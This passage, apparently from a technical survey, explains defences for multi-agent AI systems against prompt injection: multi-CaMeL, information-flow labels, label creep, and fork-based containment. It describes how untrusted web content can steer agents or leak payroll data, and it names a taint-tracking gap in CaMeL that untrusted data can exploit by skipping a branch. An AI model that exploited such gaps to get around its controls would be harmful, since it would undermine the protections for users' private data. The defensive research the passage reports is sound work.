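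The proof for multi-CaMeL covers only trees of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues think it could extend to a subagent with several parents, such as a reviewer that both the orchestrator and the payroll subagent can call. But the reviewer would have to start each call without its earlier conversations, because they might contain untrusted text. The problem remains open for peers that message each other, share a memory or pass work around in a loop.

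The tests also used no security policies, because any choice of policies would have been arbitrary and affected the results. So they measured protection against added steps, but not against private data leaking through permitted steps. Adding policies could make the system less useful. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its success on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

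Garby and colleagues also found a gap in how CaMeL's interpreter tracks sources. When a branch depends on untrusted data, the interpreter marks values changed in that branch as untrusted only if the branch runs. If the untrusted data causes the program to skip the branch, those values stay marked as trusted, even though the untrusted data determined that they didn't change. Multi-CaMeL inherits this gap, so the current software may not fully enforce what the proof guarantees for the design.

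Their own system has a stronger guarantee. Changing the untrusted input can't change the behaviour a trusted observer sees, except by stopping the program from finishing. This guarantee also rules out branch steering. A programmer can make exceptions but has to mark each one in the program. The proof assistant Lean has checked the theorems. In tests on the banking tasks, the system's agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks and succeeded at the user's tasks about as often as CaMeL without policies.

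### Other ways to track information between agents

Multi-CaMeL is a form of information-flow control, a family of methods that label data and restrict where labelled data may go. A label might record that a value is secret or came from an untrusted source. This is difficult with language models because, as *Kairos* (2026) notes, nobody has yet found a way to track individual values through a model's processing. If the orchestrator has read both a web page and a salary total, a program can't determine which of them influenced a given sentence.

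The cautious solution is to assume that everything an agent has read could affect everything it writes. FIDES, an earlier design for single agents, does roughly this. According to *SPA* (2026), FIDES combines the labels of everything in the planner's context and checks each tool call against the combined label.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several agents without restricting what they say to each other. A monitor outside the models builds a graph of every message, tool call and result, with links showing what could have influenced what. Before an action runs, the monitor checks it against written rules. For example, a rule could block any message to an outsider that depends on both an untrusted source and a secret one.

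This rule would stop the payroll file from reaching an attacker, no matter how many agents had passed on the request. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded about as rarely as with earlier information-flow methods, and agents completed substantially more tasks. But the rule would also stop the company from sending its legitimate budget to an outside accountant, because the budget also draws on a web page and on salaries.

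Blocking of this kind gets worse as labels accumulate. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico et al., 2026) studied this "label creep" in a simulation without language models. Once an agent had handled sensitive data, everything it did afterwards counted as sensitive. The baseline was an ideal topology with only the direct links each task needed. With five agents and four sensitive tool calls out of 20, an orchestrator raised the share of calls that counted as sensitive by about 5 percentage points over this baseline, because labels spread through it. Linking all the agents directly to each other removed this extra spread, but a system of 20 agents would then have 190 links to monitor instead of 20.

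Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also reduced label creep, which is a good reason to have a separate payroll subagent. But no arrangement prevented it entirely. Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need safe ways to remove labels, such as a rule that a department's salary total is less sensitive than the individual salaries.

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) uses temporary forks to contain the labels. When an agent needs to read an untrusted page, it starts a fork that inherits both its conversation and its label. Otherwise, the agent could fork to remove the label from secrets it had already read. The agent can require the fork to answer in a fixed form with no free text, such as a number in a set range or a choice from a list. The program then discards the fork's conversation, so any text planted in the page never enters the original agent's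 context.

No attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs, and agents completed between 64% and 91% of tasks, depending on the model and the test. Removing the forks reduced one model's success rate on office tasks from 88% to 56.5%. A fork's answer can still be false, so the parent should keep treating it as untrusted unless the designer has decided otherwise.

*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to assign the labels, so it can respond to the meaning of a request as well as its source. The system passes the labels along as agents delegate work, and holds back irreversible actions until it has checked the whole chain. This reduced attack success from 69.3% to 12.7% on average, while agents still completed about 89% to 92% of harmless tasks. But if the model overlooks a danger when it assigns the labels, the later checks may miss it too, so the system offers no firm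 guarantee. The tests also included openly harmful requests from users, so the 12.7% isn't comparable with multi-CaMeL's results.

### What collaborators would have to give up

Multi-CaMeL suits tool-style subagents because a narrow request usually doesn't need to quote another agent's findings. Collaborator-style subagents are useful largely because they can read each other's findings and change their plans, and Multi-CaMeL restricts both.

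In the earlier example, the payroll subagent discovers that the annual pay rise has moved from January to April. Under multi-CaMeL, the orchestrator can pass the new month to the research subagent as a value, but the research subagent's planning model can't read it. The new month will affect the search only if the plan already includes a step such as "find the month of the pay rise in the notes and search for forecasts from that month". As with deciding what data to share, planning such steps in advance is easier for a routine budget than for an open-ended investigation.

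The same problem affects reviewers and advisers. The orchestrator's program can pass a reviewer's objections to the subagent that writes the budget, whose reading model can revise the text. But if the reviewer asks for the leavers table to be checked again, no agent will do so unless the plan already contains that step.

A designer could instead apply the strict rules to only part of the system. Several research subagents could discuss public web pages freely if they had no private data and no tools that could do damage. An attacker could still mislead the whole group, but couldn't use it to leak a salary or send an email. The rest of the system would treat the group's conclusions as untrusted values, and only trusted instructions would reach the planning models of the payroll and email subagents. Peters-Gill and colleagues didn't test this design, but it follows their principle that information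 should not become more trusted just by moving from one agent to another.

If a discovery requires a new plan, the finance manager could read it and give the orchestrator a new instruction, which would count as trusted because it came from the user. This would interrupt the work and would protect the system only if the manager checked the discovery before acting on it.
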